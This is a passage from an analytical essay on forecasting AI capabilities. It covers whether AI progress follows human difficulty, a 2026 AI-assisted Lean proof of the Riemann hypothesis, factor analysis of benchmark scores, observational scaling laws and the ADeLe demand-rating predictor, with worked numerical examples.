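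The forecasters were about as doubtful about MMLU as about MATH, so they don't seem to have singled out mathematics because people find it hard. Most likely, they expected language models to improve more slowly at everything than they did. Human difficulty may have lowered their estimate for the Olympiad, but models in 2022 were also far from being able to write such proofs. Across the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends and ignored what people find difficult. They were too optimistic about the cost of clean hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

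### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is about the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

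Few people had expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for one. Tao expected the proof to come eventually, so his error was about timing. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The occurrence of one event they thought 10 percent likely is weak evidence that they were badly calibrated.

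After Claude's attempt in August, there was little sign that a proof would come in November. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros are where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". TechSpot quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from these approaches to a full proof. His remark concerned particular methods, so the November proof contradicts it only if it relied on them.

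#### Judging mathematics by elementary mistakes

The clearest example of the human-like profile assumption would be a forecast that models would stay weak at mathematics because they made elementary mistakes. Jokes about such mistakes were common, but dated forecasts that spell out the argument are hard to find. GSM-Symbolic, published in October 2024, comes close. It made no forecast, but it interpreted errors such as subtracting the smaller kiwis from a total as a sign that models imitate solution steps instead of reasoning. Nine months later, newer systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their success doesn't prove that the 2024 models could reason, but anyone who had treated the kiwi errors as a lasting limit on machine mathematics would have been wrong.

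A July 2025 statement by the mathematician Daniel Litt partly followed the human order of difficulty. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." The proof came sixteen months later. Litt judged difficulty by human working time when he compared the hour and a half or so that Olympiad contestants spend on each problem with the months or years that good research takes. But he also argued from obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, rather than from elementary mistakes, and most of these obstacles were known weaknesses of the models. He said that some might soon be overcome, so the statement was mainly a caution against assuming fast progress.

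#### What the proof implies about other abilities

People are already drawing new inferences from the proof, much as they once did from chess. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams also raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

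Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that a mathematician compared OpenAI's September result on another Millennium problem to Deep Blue's victory. The comparison is apt for the shock to the field but misleading about the machine, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude can write software and discuss poetry. Hofstadter's forecast of a generally intelligent program was wrong for chess, but it describes the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis fairly well, except for his suggestion that the program would be bored.

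Even within mathematics, AI found a proof without producing a readable explanation, whereas a person who finds a proof can normally explain it to a colleague. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A rival draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, and that mathematicians are still checking, has 900 pages. Length may explain some of the trouble, since nobody could make 17 million lines of code easy to read.

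### Where the human order held

In mathematics, AI systems have mostly progressed from problems that humans find easier to ones they find harder. Clark describes how they reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2024 and gold in July 2025. In 2025 they all missed problem 6, usually the hardest, and in 2026 several systems got perfect scores. In May 2026 a language model settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. The first Millennium problem followed in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

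A person who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is more likely than most to do good research later. Many people sensibly warned against assuming the same of AI, but a forecaster who assumed it would have been more accurate. One such warning appears in the discussion under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, where a commenter who gave AI a 30 to 35 percent chance of winning added that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities.

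In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and 20 percent for each harder one. The table shows where the tasks stood in mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
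| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one: not done |
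| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: the mathematics yes, the writing doubtful |

AI did not manage the harder task before the easier one in any area. Some of this was almost guaranteed, because a system that can make a festival film can presumably make a coherent short video. Cotra also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favored AI.

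Across different areas, AI progress did not appear to follow the human order of difficulty. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs, but Cotra could not confirm that an AI agent had organized a party for twenty children. Most parents can organize such a party, but very few could settle an open question in mathematics. Cotra had not forecast the human order either, and had given the party and the Olympiad's hardest problem the same 80 percent probability. Progress in mathematics then ran well ahead of the forecasts, while progress in logistics roughly matched them.

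## Predicting performance from data about models

The arithmetic from the example of 100 people and two tasks also works if the people are replaced with language models. Researchers have tested hundreds of models on the same benchmarks, and a model that beats the others on one benchmark usually beats them on the rest.

### One number for many benchmarks

To look for a pattern in such scores, researchers borrow *factor analysis* from psychology. It searches for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between tests. With a single factor, each model gets one number, and

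score ≈ average score on that test + loading × the model's number,

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. A factor that explains 66 percent of the variance accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between models.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) explained differences in performance between models, for which they needed three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied a similar method to models not yet trained to follow instructions.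 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) again found a single factor.

| | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% by one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | – | nearly 80% by one, 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | – | 75% by one |
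| People, for comparison | – | – | 0.45 to 0.50 | 40% to 50% by one |

If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and two tests have a correlation of *r*, a test-taker in the top half on one has a ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π chance of being in the top half on the other. That is 76 percent for a correlation of 0.73, and about 66 percent for the correlations usual in people. Mitchell's claim that skills predict one another in people but not in AI is therefore wrong as a general statement about benchmark scores. A model's benchmark record is good evidence even though its abilities are jagged.

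The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, though. Ilić and Gignac took nine of their 12 tests from one benchmark, MMLU, and none of the 12 covered spatial ability. Their tests were also very long, which reduces noise and raises correlations. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the usual human figure.

A bigger problem is who belongs to the group. Among children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. Among ten-year-olds the correlation would mostly disappear. For models, suppose that an old generation averages 20 percent on each of two tests and an equally large new one averages 80 percent. Within each generation, scores on the two tests vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation across both generations is

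30² ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.9,

but it is zero for somebody choosing between two new models.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that such figures are higher for benchmarks that span many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's number of parameters correlated 0.54 with its general factor, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor models mistake size for an ability. This may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's index but not on Epoch's own work.

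Abilities can also move in opposite directions. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text.

### A shared ranking with a shared weakness

Epoch's index relies most heavily on a single number. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The index now combines 41 benchmarks. When it covered 39, the scores it implied matched the real ones very closely, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, but Epoch also found a second dimension, which the title calls "Claudiness".

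None of this shows that a model has a human-like competence profile. The scores in the next table are invented.

| | Vocabulary | Programming | Contest mathematics | Counting mugs in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| Model B | 65% | 50% | 40% | 4% |
| Model C | 80% | 70% | 60% | 6% |
| Model D | 95% | 90% | 80% | 8% |
| Typical adult | 70% | 5% | 5% | 98% |

The models rank in the same order on every task. Every correlation between tasks is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variance. Someone who knows that model D is the best programmer can correctly predict that it will also be the best at counting mugs, but model D still miscounts the mugs in 92 percent of the pictures.

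This is because the formula for a single factor treats each test's average as a separate term, so the factor explains only how models differ around that average. The human-like profile assumption is largely about the averages, because the people who make it expect any capable system to score high on tasks they themselves find easy. If all four models scored zero on the mug task, the task would have no effect on the factors. The ADeLe Team, who developed a different method, make this point about any ability that all models share or all lack.

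Real benchmarks cause the same problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to put people on Epoch's scale and found that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The paper tested a version of the index with four separate skills.

Predicting a model's score requires knowing how the model compares with other models and how hard the task is for models. Epoch AI can convert an index value into an expected score on each of its benchmarks because many models have already been tested on them, but it has no such conversion for answering a particular company's emails.

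### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues used the factors to make forecasts, which they call *observational scaling laws*. They first reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on. The leading three roughly reflected general ability, reasoning and programming. Using weaker models, they then fitted a formula for a more complex task:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃.

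Finally, they entered the stronger model's numbers. Using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. Programming ability mattered most. Within a family of models, the numbers also rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training, so developers can forecast a larger model's performance before they build it.

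These forecasts don't use any comparison with people, but they require results from weaker models on the task. They also predict an average score, so a user can't use them to work out which questions the model will get wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that its own model, which separates size from ability, predicted performance on held-out tasks better.

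### Rating a task by what it demands

A new task has no scores yet, but somebody can read it and judge what it requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turned this idea into a method, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes as a way to predict success even on tasks that a model has never encountered. Nature published the study in April 2026. (Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study that found errors at almost every level of human difficulty.)

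The method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each question and rates its demands from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person.
2. The model under study answers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
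3. On each scale, the model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Only questions on which no other demand is higher count toward this.
4. A predictor estimates the chance of success on a new question from its ratings and from a further number for how hard the answer is to guess.

For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantities. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science and got 62 percent of the relevant questions right. Adding enough copies of the hardest questions to a benchmark would lower that percentage to below 40 without changing the ability of 4.3.

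The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models did better at logic, quantities and picking out relevant information, a difference that a single average score would not have shown.

#### One prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because one demand is well above the model's ability. They also give a simple formula that can turn such differences into a probability. On each scale,

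chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − demand)).

The names of the scales in this table are invented.

| | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social understanding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Comprehension | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Knowledge of law | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

One version of the formula combines the chances by multiplying them and taking the root. Leaving out the term for guessing, this gives

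(0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88)^¼ = 0.52.

That is an even chance, although the model's logical reasoning is far too weak for the question. With 18 scales, one weakness counts for even less. If the other 17 each gave 95 percent, a single 12 percent would lower the prediction only to 85 percent. This kind of averaging suits jagged models badly, because a model that lacks one necessary ability will normally fail however good its other abilities are.

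The researchers' main predictor, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), avoids this problem. It learns from a model's own results which combinations of demands lead to failure, so it can learn that one excessive demand is enough to cause failure.

#### How well it predicted

The researchers compared the random forest with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a small language model trained to predict success, and the other used an average of numerical codes for the words. The AUC here is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both measures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

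| | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | | | |
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Demand ratings | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Trained language model | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Word codes | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A predictor that knew only the model's average score would give every question the same probability, so its AUC would be 0.5. Gans's user who knows only the average would do no better, so an AUC of 0.75 on an unfamiliar benchmark is a real improvement.

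On known tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained language model at separating successes from failures. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, but it was close to zero for the strongest of the 15 models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC on new benchmarks was 0.710 with the ratings and 0.704 with the trained language model. The ratings still gave much better calibrated probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.015 compared with 0.095 for the trained language model.

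It is less clear that the detailed profile explains the success. With only three of the 19 numbers (how unusual the question was, how long it would take and how hard it was to guess), the predictor had an AUC of 0.74 on known tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. With six selected numbers, its AUC on new benchmarks was 0.742, compared with 0.747 for all 19. Leaving out the first three and using the other 16 gave 0.731, so the numbers contain a lot of overlapping information.

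### Human assumptions in the scales

The method measures each ability separately, so it doesn't assume that abilities correlate in models as they do in people. But within each scale, it relies on how hard questions are for people. The researchers adapted most of their scales from research on people, animals and AI, and set the levels by the rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*. That is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

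This works as long as models also find the higher levels harder, which they generally did. It could fail when a question is hard for a model for a reason that no scale measures. For example, counting the letters in "strawberry" would presumably rate low on every scale, so the predictor would have wrongly predicted success for the models of 2024. Ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 would differ only on the scale for unusual questions, and only if GPT-4o's ratings reflected how rare each shift is. Researchers could test this by rating such pairs and checking whether the predictor gives the two questions different chances of success.

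A separate worry is that GPT-4o rated the questions, and its ratings may not capture what makes a question hard for a model. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But agreement with people doesn't rule out the problem. The best defense of the ratings is that they helped predict results on questions the predictor had not seen. GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUC of 0.88 on known tasks. This might be because it rated questions partly by what it found hard, although Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable.

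The questions were also more clear-cut than most real work. The researchers chose text questions with objective answers that a program could grade, then removed many that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and others on which two grading models disagreed. It would be hard to write such a question about a patient who leaves out the most important symptom.

The published profiles are also out of date. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have come out since it developed the scales. The set also contains few questions at level 5, where the best models already succeeded fairly often. To estimate abilities above level 5, the researchers fitted a curve that they assumed would reach zero at level 20, so an estimate such as 6 is an extrapolation. They propose adding higher levels.

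### What this adds to trying the model out

The business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails can give it some real emails and check the replies. This tests the model on the intended job and requires no theory of abilities. But a small trial can miss problems. A model that gets 5 percent of emails wrong has a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) of handling 30 of them without an error. The trial is also weak evidence of how the model would handle kinds of email that were not among the 30.

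Demand ratings could help the owner plan the trial. Dozens of models are on sale, so the owner could start with those whose profiles suit the job, and include more of the emails that they are predicted to get wrong. If a model then fails on several emails that share a high demand, such as keeping track of what each of three people knows, the owner has reason to expect failures on similar emails. This takes little work once somebody has run the question set on the model, because a language model can rate the emails and the predictor trains in seconds on a laptop.

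The predicted probabilities deserve less trust because they are based on exam-like questions, and the emails may be difficult in ways that the scales don't cover. They also apply to a single try, so they don't show whether the model would get the same email right every time. If the predictor gives each of 100 emails a 90 percent chance of success and the model answers only 60 of them properly in a trial, the owner should trust the trial result over the prediction.
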